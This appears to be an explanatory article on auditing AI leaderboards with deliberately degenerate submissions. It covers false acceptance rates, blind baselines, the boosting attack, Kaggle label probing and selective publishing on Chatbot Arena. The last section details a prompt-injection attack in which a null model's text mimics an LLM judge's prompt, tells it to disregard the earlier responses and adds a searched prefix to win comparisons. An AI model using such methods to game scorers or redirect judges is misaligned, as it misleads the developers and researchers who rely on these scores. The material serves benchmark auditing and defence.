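# Auditing AI leaderboards with deliberately degenerate submissions

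## What a degenerate submission is and what its score shows

AI leaderboards are public tables that rank language models, and the agents that run on them, by their scores on standard, mostly automatic tests. Developers use the tables to choose between models and follow progress, so an error in a test can mislead many people. An auditor can look for such errors by entering a degenerate submission, a program that cannot do the task because its author left out everything it would need. It may return the same sentence to every question or stop before taking any action. The auditor knows in advance what score it deserves, usually zero, so any higher score reveals an error in the measurement.

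The errors can be large. τ-bench tests how well an agent handles customers' requests under a company's rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of its airline tasks. Some of these tasks involve requests the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the airline's database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

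### Leaderboards, benchmarks, harnesses and scorers

A benchmark is a test. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 1,045 leaderboards and divided a benchmark into five parts: the task, the protocol (the rules for running it), the data, the ground truth (the answers that count as right) and the metrics. A leaderboard collects scores on one or more benchmarks and ranks the entries.

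Leaderboards get their entries in different ways, and some use more than one. On 62% of those that Zhao and colleagues studied, operators or outside contributors supply finished scores, often copied from research papers. On 41%, the operators or independent judges run the model. On 9%, contributors run the model themselves and send in its outputs for scoring, and about 3% rank models by comparing them in pairs. Where contributors send in outputs, someone who wants to test or cheat the leaderboard can upload a file that repeats one sentence as easily as a real model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that operators rerun a sample of each submission to catch manipulation.

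The harness is the software that runs the tasks, hosts the agent and calls the scorer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks, records each step and adds up the results, and an agent harness, which gives a model tools and lets it act. The scorer, which Anthropic calls a grader, turns an output or a final state into a score. That score can depend heavily on what the scorer checks. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

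Most scorers belong to one of a few types:

- Answer matching compares a response with a stored answer. Strict versions require the whole text to match, and looser ones accept any response that contains the answer somewhere.
- State comparison examines what the agent left behind, such as files, settings or database records. AppWorld, OSWorld and AndroidWorld work this way, according to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026). MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, comes close but scores the request that the agent sent, without reading the record afterwards.
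- Test suites run the code that the agent wrote. SWE-bench, which consists of real faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, passes a patch only if the failing tests now succeed and the other tests still do.
- An LLM judge is a language model in the role of scorer. With a reference answer in hand, it decides whether the response agrees with that answer. Without one, it either gives the response a mark or picks the better of two responses. The second method yields a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's response to a reference model's.
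- Human votes come from people who compare two anonymous responses and choose one, as on Chatbot Arena. A new model may wait weeks or months for enough votes, which is why many developers turned to LLM judges.

Many benchmarks mix these methods. WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites, combines answer matching, an LLM judge and state comparison, so three scorers with different weaknesses may grade the same dummy entry.

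### Kinds of degenerate submission

Degenerate submissions go by several names. A null model stands in for a language model and returns the same fixed text whatever the input. A do-nothing agent ends at once, without acting on its environment or giving an answer. "Dummy agent" covers any simple degenerate agent, including ones that act at random or list every possible answer. A weak model may solve a few tasks honestly, so a score of 5% could be fair for it, but not for any of these entries.

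Degenerate submissions can be sorted by what they draw on, and the simplest draw on nothing. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give people who design agent benchmarks a checklist that includes running an agent that gives empty responses on every task and treating any task on which it scores above zero as faulty.

Other entries exploit regularities in the data. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) describes an "answer-only" baseline, in which a language model picks the most likely answer choice without seeing the question. On a well-made test, this baseline should score about as well as random guessing. A higher score means the wording of the choices reveals some of the answers.

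Someone who can submit repeatedly can also use feedback from past scores, sending in many random answer sheets and keeping the best without learning anything about the subject. An entry can also target the judge's prompt, the text into which the harness pastes each response before the LLM judge reads it. The judge may then treat part of the response as part of its instructions. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used this weakness in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* to give a null model an 86.5% win rate on a well-known leaderboard. An entry that can access the scoring program may also change the tests or their results.

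| What the entry uses | Example | Deserved score | What a higher score exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A do-nothing agent or an empty reply | Zero | The scorer passes a missing answer or an untouched environment |
| Patterns in the data | Choosing an answer without the question | Chance level | The choices or the answer key contain clues |
| Feedback from past scores | The best of many random answer sheets | Chance level | Repeated scoring on the same questions rewards luck |
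| The judge's prompt | A null model whose text resembles the judge's instructions | Zero, or the lowest mark | The judge confuses the response with its instructions |
| Access to the scoring program | Code that alters the reported test results | Zero | The harness does not keep the entry away from the scorer |

Wang and colleagues classify the faults of benchmarks instead, and their eight classes fit this table only loosely. Four concern access to the scoring program: the agent and the scorer share an environment, the scorer runs material that the agent controls, the scorer relies on results that the agent could have altered, or the agent has permissions it does not need. A fifth is the weakness in judges' prompts. Empty and random entries tend to expose two more, loose text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. The last class, answers left where an agent can read them, fits no row naturally,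 because an agent that copies a leaked answer submits a correct result and the scorer grades that answer correctly.

### Outcome validity and task validity

The copied answer is correct, but it does not show that the system has the ability being tested. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two properties that bear on this. Outcome validity means that a passing score shows the agent completed the task, which isn't the case when an incorrect patch passes SWE-bench's tests. Task validity means that only a system with the capability under test can complete the task, and a leaked answer violates it. A score supports a claim about capability when both properties hold.

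Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use a related idea, protocol validity, which requires that the intended capability remain necessary for success. They measure the damage from a shortcut as the score with the exploit minus the score by the intended route, and found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 in their paired comparisons. The intended-route score takes work to establish for a real agent, which might have solved some tasks without the exploit. For a degenerate submission, that score is the deserved score, so one run is enough.

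A dummy's score does not always show which property failed. Zhu and colleagues present the do-nothing result on τ-bench as a failure of task validity, since the agent passes without knowing any ticketing rules. In their detailed assessment they also list it under outcome checks, which call for end states that trivial behaviour will not reproduce. Either classification is defensible. If the task is to leave the database alone, the agent completed it and the task is too easy. If the task is to look up the ticket and turn the customer down, the agent did neither and the scorer passed it anyway. The right fix depends on which task the designers intended.

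### Reading the score as a false acceptance rate

The score of a degenerate submission also has a precise meaning, at least for benchmarks that mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. Let p be the share of tasks that a system truly completes. Let r be the rate at which the scorer rejects successes, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of failed attempts that the scorer marks as successes. A pass can come about in two ways. Either the system completes the task and the scorer accepts the result, which happens with probability p(1 − r), or the system fails and the scorer accepts the result anyway, with probability (1 − p)f. The expected score S is the sum:

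S = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

A degenerate submission has p = 0, so the first term is zero and the second is f. The submission's score is therefore the false acceptance rate on its own output.

The statisticians Rogan and Gladen used this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In medical terms, 1 − r is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the classical misclassification relationship, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

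Suppose that a system truly completes 40% of its tasks, that the scorer rejects 5% of successes and that it accepts 10% of failures. Out of 100 tasks the system completes 40, and the scorer passes 38 of them. It fails the other 60, and the scorer passes 6. The leaderboard shows 44%:

S = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44

The system gains four points that it did not earn, although the scorer also took two away. A stronger system has fewer failures for the scorer to wrongly accept and more successes for it to wrongly reject, so the bias shrinks as p rises and then changes sign. The two kinds of error cancel at p = f/(f + r), which is two thirds in this example. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with f = 0.3 and r = 0.1, which overstates the accuracy of every system whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for every system above that.

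Anyone who knows both error rates can run the calculation backwards:

p = (S − f)/(1 − r − f)

Here that gives 0.34/0.85, or 0.40 again. A degenerate submission measures only f, but that is enough for a lower bound. Setting r to zero gives 0.34/0.90, or about 0.38, and any larger r would raise the result. The true success rate is therefore at least about 38%, as long as the system's own failures are accepted at the same rate as the dummy's.

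Measuring r takes different evidence. The counterpart of a dummy is a reference solution, a known correct answer or action sequence. An entry made up of reference solutions has p = 1 and scores 1 − r, but this r applies only to those solutions, and the scorer may still reject other correct ones. Reviewing recorded failures can also find wrongly rejected work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failed. The sample contained no recorded passes, so the review could not show whether a scorer had accepted failed attempts, such as those of a do-nothing agent.

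### Where this reading breaks down

The condition about the system's own failures matters because the false acceptance rate f depends on the wrong answers as well as on the scorer, and a dummy's wrong answers are unusual. On τ-bench, a real agent may fail the refund task by granting the refund, which changes the database, so the scorer marks the attempt wrong. For an agent that fails in this way, the do-nothing score of 38% greatly overstates f.

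A dummy's score can also greatly understate a scorer's faults. An empty patch leaves SWE-bench's failing tests failing and scores zero. Yet Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked, with patches that did not resolve the issue. Those patches were nearly right, and the tests missed their errors. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a scorer is sound than a high score is that it is faulty, because each undeserved pass points to a fault in a particular task, whether or not any real system benefits from it.

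A scorer's false acceptance rate can differ even between two ordinary models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two smaller models' reasoning on engineering questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, with the final answer letter removed. The judge accepted about 36% of the wrong answers from Gemma 3 12B and about 20% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The 95% interval for the difference is 7 to 25 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. There is little reason to expect a judge to accept a null model's fixed sentence at either rate.

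On multiple-choice and yes/no questions, an entry can be right by luck. An entry that guesses at random among K options deserves a score of 1/K on average, so p in the formula is 1/K rather than zero. A perfect scorer, with r and f both zero, will report that score on average, and only the excess over it points to a fault. An empty reply still deserves zero, since it chooses nothing.

Some benchmarks adjust for random guessing in the metric itself. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests the understanding of audiovisual art, subtracts 1/K from the result on each single-answer question, where K is the number of options, and divides by 1 − 1/K. With four options, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses a third of a point, so random guessing averages zero. The score for a constant answer, however, depends on the answer key. If "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, an entry that always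 answers "yes" will have 60% accuracy even if the scorer makes no errors.

Chance level also rises when someone picks the best of several attempts. If ten people answer a 100-question yes/no test by tossing coins, each will score about 50%, but the top score among them will average about 58%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) therefore compares a model's best result over several prompts with the best result expected from the same number of random guessers. On two of its tasks, the language model OLMo-7B scored above the ordinary chance level but below this higher one.

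## Gaining rank with random, constant or blind predictions

Before anyone used LLM judges, researchers showed that entries could climb leaderboards without doing the task well. Some exploited regularities in the answers, and others exploited the scores that leaderboards returned. The original studies, from 2015 to 2018, concern small classifiers and prediction contests, but their methods still work on much newer benchmarks.

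### Answering from part of the input

A majority-class predictor always gives the most common answer. Its score is the usual baseline that a real model has to beat, but a model that sees only part of each question can often set a much higher one.

The classic case is natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on how the sentences relate, so a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority-class predictor. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this on two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of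 the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for the majority class. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%.

The clues came from how crowd workers had written the sentences. The workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. To contradict the premise, many added a negation such as "nobody" or "not". When the hypothesis might or might not be true, they tended to add a purpose or a cause, which made it longer. When it had to be true, they often removed detail, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". The example in their instructions contained some of the same patterns and probably encouraged them.

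*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten datasets. The blind model clearly beat the majority-class baseline on six of them, and on one it also beat the best reported result. Gururangan and colleagues cite a similar case from a test in which systems choose the right ending for a short story. Models trained on the endings alone matched the state of the art.

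Gururangan and colleagues tested how much real systems relied on these clues by splitting the SNLI test set into questions their blind classifier got right and questions it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on the whole set, 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. All three models scored about 14 or 15 points lower on the second part than on the whole set, and their ranking stayed the same. The missing clues may not explain the whole drop, since questions without verbal clues may also be harder in other ways.

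Question-only baselines served the same purpose in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the VQA benchmark's creators published such baselines themselves. On another benchmark, Visual7W, models given only the question and the answer choices could compete with models also given the image.

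### Blind models on newer benchmarks

Today's language models complicate this test because they can answer many questions about an image from general knowledge. For example, a model can estimate a refrigerator's height without seeing it. Brown and colleagues therefore separate the effect of general knowledge from that of patterns in the benchmark itself. They divide the test set into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored every part. The improvement over the model's score before training shows how much the patterns add.

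| Benchmark | Content | Blind score before training | Blind score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | Visual tasks such as judging depth | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | Questions selected because they need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | General video understanding | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | Multimodal questions that need expert knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 |

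The two benchmarks with large gains use questions made from templates, and the patterns in them are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. On MMMU the training added nothing, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from knowledge it already had.

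A developer can pick up such patterns without ever seeing the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so nearly all of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning required no video. They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. The trained model's score without videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with them fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7.

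A blind model has also taken first place on a medical benchmark. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on questions from the same source may have given it an advantage over the other models, but it can't deserve first place on a test of reading X-rays when it has never seen one.

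Without this special training, four leading models of late 2025 still kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues left out the images. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. An auditor who announces the missing input may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark a blind model can answer.

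Asadi and colleagues also tried to repair three benchmarks by deleting every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of them. The deletions overstate how many questions can be answered without the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions, so many of the deleted questions may well have needed the image.

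A stricter version of the blind test also hides the question. The commonsense study's answer-only baseline did this for text, and *MedQA-MM* (2026) does it for medical images. One of its two trained guessers receives the answer options and some information about the dataset, but neither the question nor the image. The other receives the question and the options. Comparing their scores helps to locate the clues, but the second guesser is also a larger model, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole difference.

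### The boosting attack

Blind models need some regularity in the data. An entrant who can submit repeatedly doesn't even need that, because the scores themselves carry information about the hidden answers. The boosting attack collects this information from answer sheets filled in at random. For a test of n yes/no items on which the leaderboard reports accuracy, it goes like this:

1. Submit k random answer sheets and note their scores.
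2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below one half, so that a sheet with 48% right becomes one with 52% right.
3. For each item, take the majority answer across all k sheets, and submit the result.

The score of a random sheet varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Reversing the bad sheets turns each shortfall into an equal surplus, so every sheet now sits above one half by the size of its original deviation. For a normal distribution, the average size of a deviation is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The average surplus ε is therefore

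ε = 1/(2√n) × √(2/π) = 1/√(2πn)

With 1,000 items this is about 0.013, so the average sheet has 51.3% of its answers right. That is a tiny advantage, but the majority vote adds up many of them. On any one item, each sheet is right with probability 1/2 + ε, independently of the other sheets. The number of correct votes has a mean of k/2 + kε and a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if this number exceeds k/2, which means that it must not fall more than kε below its mean. That distance is 2ε√k standard deviations, so the expected public accuracy is

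Φ(2ε√k) = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For k = n = 1,000, this gives Φ(0.80), or about 0.79. The best single sheet out of the thousand would score only about 0.55.

The result depends only on the ratio of submissions to items. One submission per ten items gives about 60%, and four per item give about 94%. The final sheet still scores 50% on new items, because none of the reported scores depended on those items' answers.

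Zheng (2015) simulated this version of the attack on 1,000 items in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*. The public score rose from 0.5 to about 0.8 within 1,000 submissions, which agrees with the formula. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the original version, in which the attacker discards the sheets that score below one half instead of reversing them. This leaves about half as many votes, so the formula gives roughly 0.71 for k = n.

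Blum and Hardt modelled their simulation on Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. Kaggle scores the public leaderboard on one part of the hidden data and decides the final ranking on the rest. Of the simulation's 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attack raised the public score steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. Rounding the scores offers little protection, because the attack still works if each reported score is within about 1/√n of the true one, where n is the number of labels used for the public score. For 4,000 labels, that margin is about 0.016, while Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places.

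Kaggle's separate final ranking stops this attack from winning a prize, but the public leaderboard can still mislead everyone during the contest. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items for which the system never reported a score. The attack also weakens when each item has many possible answers. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman and Hardt (2019) proved a limit on worst-case score inflation, and this limit mostly shrinks as the number of classes grows. They also noted little concrete evidence of serious overfitting from repeated use of the popular multiclass benchmarks. The boosting attack shows how far a score can drift from the truth, but it is weak evidence of how often scores have drifted in practice.

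### The Ladder

Revealing less about scores can make a leaderboard harder to game. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm records each participant's best score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed margin, η, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score again, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

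This removes most of the information the boosting attack uses. Once a lucky random sheet has set the highest score, later ones rarely beat it, and the attacker learns almost nothing from those that don't. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to use only the sheets that improved the displayed score, but the Ladder's score still stayed within the range that luck alone would give the best of k random sheets.

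They also proved a bound on the error, which they define as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true performance of the participant's best submission so far. With a suitable margin, the error is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The proof relies on the small number of updates. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each update must improve the record by at least η, so there can be at most about 1/η updates. This limits how many different feedback histories a participant can see, and therefore how many different submissions can result from them. Ordinary sampling theory can then bound the error for all of them at once. The bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through its logarithm, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the attack's gain initially grows with √k. Blum and Hardt also showed that no method can guarantee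 an error below the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/2). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) later narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds with a new algorithm.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The version they used, which sets its own margin from the variation in the data, produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's system. In the top ten, two entries changed places on the final leaderboard and three on the public one, and the differences between the two systems were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in this contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that isn't being gamed. The evidence that it protects against gaming comes from the simulated attack and the proof.

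Zheng found that the version of the Ladder that sets its own margin is open to a different attack, which improves a submission in very small steps. Zheng also found that someone with many accounts can collect feedback on each of them, and that if they use a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng estimates that the Ladder's guarantee needs about 1,000 items for a precision of 0.1 and about a million for 0.01. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, too few for the guarantee to separate systems that are several points apart.

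### Reading hidden labels with constant submissions

Random submissions are an inefficient way to learn about hidden answers, while a few constant predictions can directly reveal summary statistics. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a notebook about a Kaggle contest that ran from 2011 to 2013, shows how the scores of two constant predictions determine the mean and mean square of the hidden values on a logarithmic scale.

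*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) describes using this technique in a live competition, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge. Contestants receive mathematics problems that a language model has solved and predict whether each success is "robust", meaning it survives rewording and similar changes, or "spurious". The leaderboard for small models used 14 hidden cases from four models.

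An entry that answered "spurious" every time scored 7, so seven cases were spurious and seven were robust. The team then made four more submissions, each of which answered "robust" for one model's cases and "spurious" for the rest. Compared with the first entry, each submission gained a point for every robust case from that model and lost a point for every spurious one, so the change from 7 equals the model's robust cases minus its spurious ones. The scores were 8, 8, 6 and 6, so two models had one more robust case than spurious, and the other two had one fewer.

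To turn these differences into counts, the team needed to know how many cases each model had. It listed every combination consistent with all 17 of its recorded scores, and only one remained:

| Model | Score of the probe | Cases | Robust | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

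An entry that labels every case with the more common label for its model now gets 9 of 14 right without looking at the problems. The team's real method estimates a problem's difficulty from the model's internal activity and uses the recovered balances to set its thresholds. It got 10 right, but Ishraq and colleagues acknowledge that a one-case difference is very weak evidence that the method works. They also tested it on 34 labelled cases that the organisers had released, where it got 28 right and constant answers got 18.

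The same team also used the reversing step of the boosting attack. One of its earlier methods scored 4 of 14, which suggested that it was ranking the cases backwards, and the reversed version scored 10. Random guessing would score 4 or lower, or 10 or higher, about 18% of the time, so the improvement could easily have been luck. The final test uses 30 to 50 new problems. If their balance differs from that of the hidden set, what the team learned from the hidden set could mislead its method.

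### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena's scores come from people's votes, so there is no fixed answer key to recover. Chance still affects every score, and a developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best one will tend to publish one whose score was raised by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could do this, because they did not have to publish the scores of their private tests. From January to March 2025, the study counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

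The most telling experiment used entries whose correct result was known in advance, as with a degenerate submission. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies should have received the same score, but they received 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Part of that second gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a developer who picks the better version for that reason has done nothing wrong.

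LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores do not really differ. This is correct. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. Two identical copies would then differ by 17 points or more in roughly a quarter of such tests. But a developer can exploit this noise by running many private tests. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

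The two sides disagree more sharply about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent. In one place, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in. LMArena also said that any developer could test privately, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

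Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every private score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. New votes dilute the lucky votes that helped a variant get selected, but don't remove them. Calculating the published score only from votes cast after the selection would remove the bias completely. Kaggle avoids the same kind of bias by basing its final rankings on data that contestants couldn't probe.

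## A constant response that beat leading models under an LLM judge

Benchmarks with an LLM judge have no answer key to recover, but an attacker can target the judge's prompt instead. In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues did this with a null model that matched or beat the best verified entries on three popular benchmarks.

### How the three benchmarks score a response

AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench all test how well a model answers open-ended requests. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4-1106-Preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, as the judge for all three.

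For each of AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 instructions, the harness pastes the instruction and two responses into the judge's prompt. One response comes from the entrant and the other from a reference model, which, like the judge, is GPT-4-1106-Preview. The responses appear in random order, each with a one-letter label, and the judge replies with the label of the better one. The harness records the probability that the judge gives to the entrant's label and averages it over all instructions to get the raw win rate.

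Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 instructions and uses an older GPT-4 as its reference model. Its judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two models' responses, explains its reasoning and chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other. MT-Bench has 80 questions and no reference model. Its judge writes a short explanation and scores the response from 1 to 10.

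AlpacaEval's judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by telling GPT-4-1106-Preview to be either concise or detailed. Its concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against its ordinary answers, and its detailed answers won 64.3%.

Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions about that model:

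P(win) = σ(a + b·γ + φ·tanh(d/s))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term a is the model's general strength relative to the reference model. The term γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference model, and b lets the model's relative strength vary with that difficulty. The last term accounts for length, where d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the reference answer, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one.

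The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(a + b·γ), the same prediction with the length term set to zero. This correction narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98.

### A failed first attempt

Zheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who must submit the same text for every instruction and can see neither the test instructions nor the judge's parameters. The attacker can query the judge and knows its prompt because the benchmarks publish it.

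The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts, most of which praised their own accuracy and clarity or asked for a high rating. On AlpacaEval 2.0, such texts won less than 1% of comparisons, close to the zero that a constant response should score. Even directly ordering the judge to choose the null model's label didn't work.

Earlier research had also suggested that an attacker would struggle to fool a judge that compares two responses. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that raise a judge's score for any text they follow. They built each phrase one word at a time, trying the words in an English word list and keeping the one that raised the average score most. They used a small model, FlanT5-xl, as the judge.

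When the judge gave marks out of 5, adding a four-word phrase raised the average overall mark from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies in a dialogue. When the same judge compared pairs, the best phrases raised the average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparison is harder to attack because the phrase has to work whatever the other text is, and they recommend it as a defence even though it takes more computation. Some of the phrases found to raise marks also worked when Llama 2, Mistral or GPT-3.5 was the judge, more reliably for dialogue than for summaries.

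Zheng and colleagues adapted this word search to a null model, where the phrase does not follow a genuine answer. The adapted attack won 0.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, as did an adapted version of another published attack.

### Replacing the comparison

The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt rather than presenting arguments in its own favor, so that the judge compared counterfeit responses instead of the real ones. The text first appears to close the field that holds the null model's response. It then includes an instruction to disregard the responses above, followed by what looks like a new task in which the instruction is to produce no output and both models' responses are empty. All of this is inside the entrant's response, but the judge receives it as part of one continuous prompt, with no reliable marker of where the harness's formatting ends and the entrant's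 begins.

Because the harness varies the order of the responses, one text has to win from both positions, and it does so in different ways:

- When the null model's response comes second, the real reference answer stands before the counterfeit task. The last comparison in the prompt is between two empty responses, which are equally good. GPT-4 tends to choose the first of two such responses, and the counterfeit task lists the null model's label first.
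- When the null model's response comes first, the reference answer follows the counterfeit task and looks like part of it. The other model now seems to have written a long answer after an instruction to write nothing, so the judge prefers the null model's empty response.

Benchmarks vary the order of the two answers so that a judge's preference for one position cancels out. This works for ordinary answers, which gain from the preference in one order and lose from it in the other. The constant response gains in one order but avoids the loss in the other, because the reference answer then appears to break the fake instruction.

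This text alone reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Two simpler versions that imitated fewer parts of the prompt reached only 16.9% and 38.8%, so the imitation had to be fairly complete. Zheng and colleagues wrote separate texts to match the prompts of the other two benchmarks. MT-Bench gives the judge no second response to compare, so the text for it imitates the judge's rating instructions and adds a fake question.

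### Tuning a prefix by random search

Zheng and colleagues then improved the text by adding a prefix, a string of tokens that they found by trial and error. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the search replaces one randomly chosen token with another and asks the judge to assess the new text on several instructions. It adds up a loss over these instructions:

L = Σ −log P(the judge chooses the null model)

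The search keeps the change if L is no higher than the best value so far. Over many steps, the prefix turns into gibberish that pushes the judge towards the null model. The same kind of search made little progress on GPT-4 without the counterfeit layout, so the search needed the layout as a starting point.

The training instructions came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, because the attacker cannot see the test instructions. For AlpacaEval 2.0, the search used 10 instructions and 384 steps, or 3,840 assessments, and twice that if it tried each text in both positions. It used 8 instructions and 96 steps for Arena-Hard-Auto, and 4 instructions and 64 steps for MT-Bench. Anyone who can pay for a few thousand queries could run an attack on this scale.

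The table compares the results with the best verified entries as of 1 October 2024.

| Measure | Structured text alone | With the searched prefix | Best verified entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

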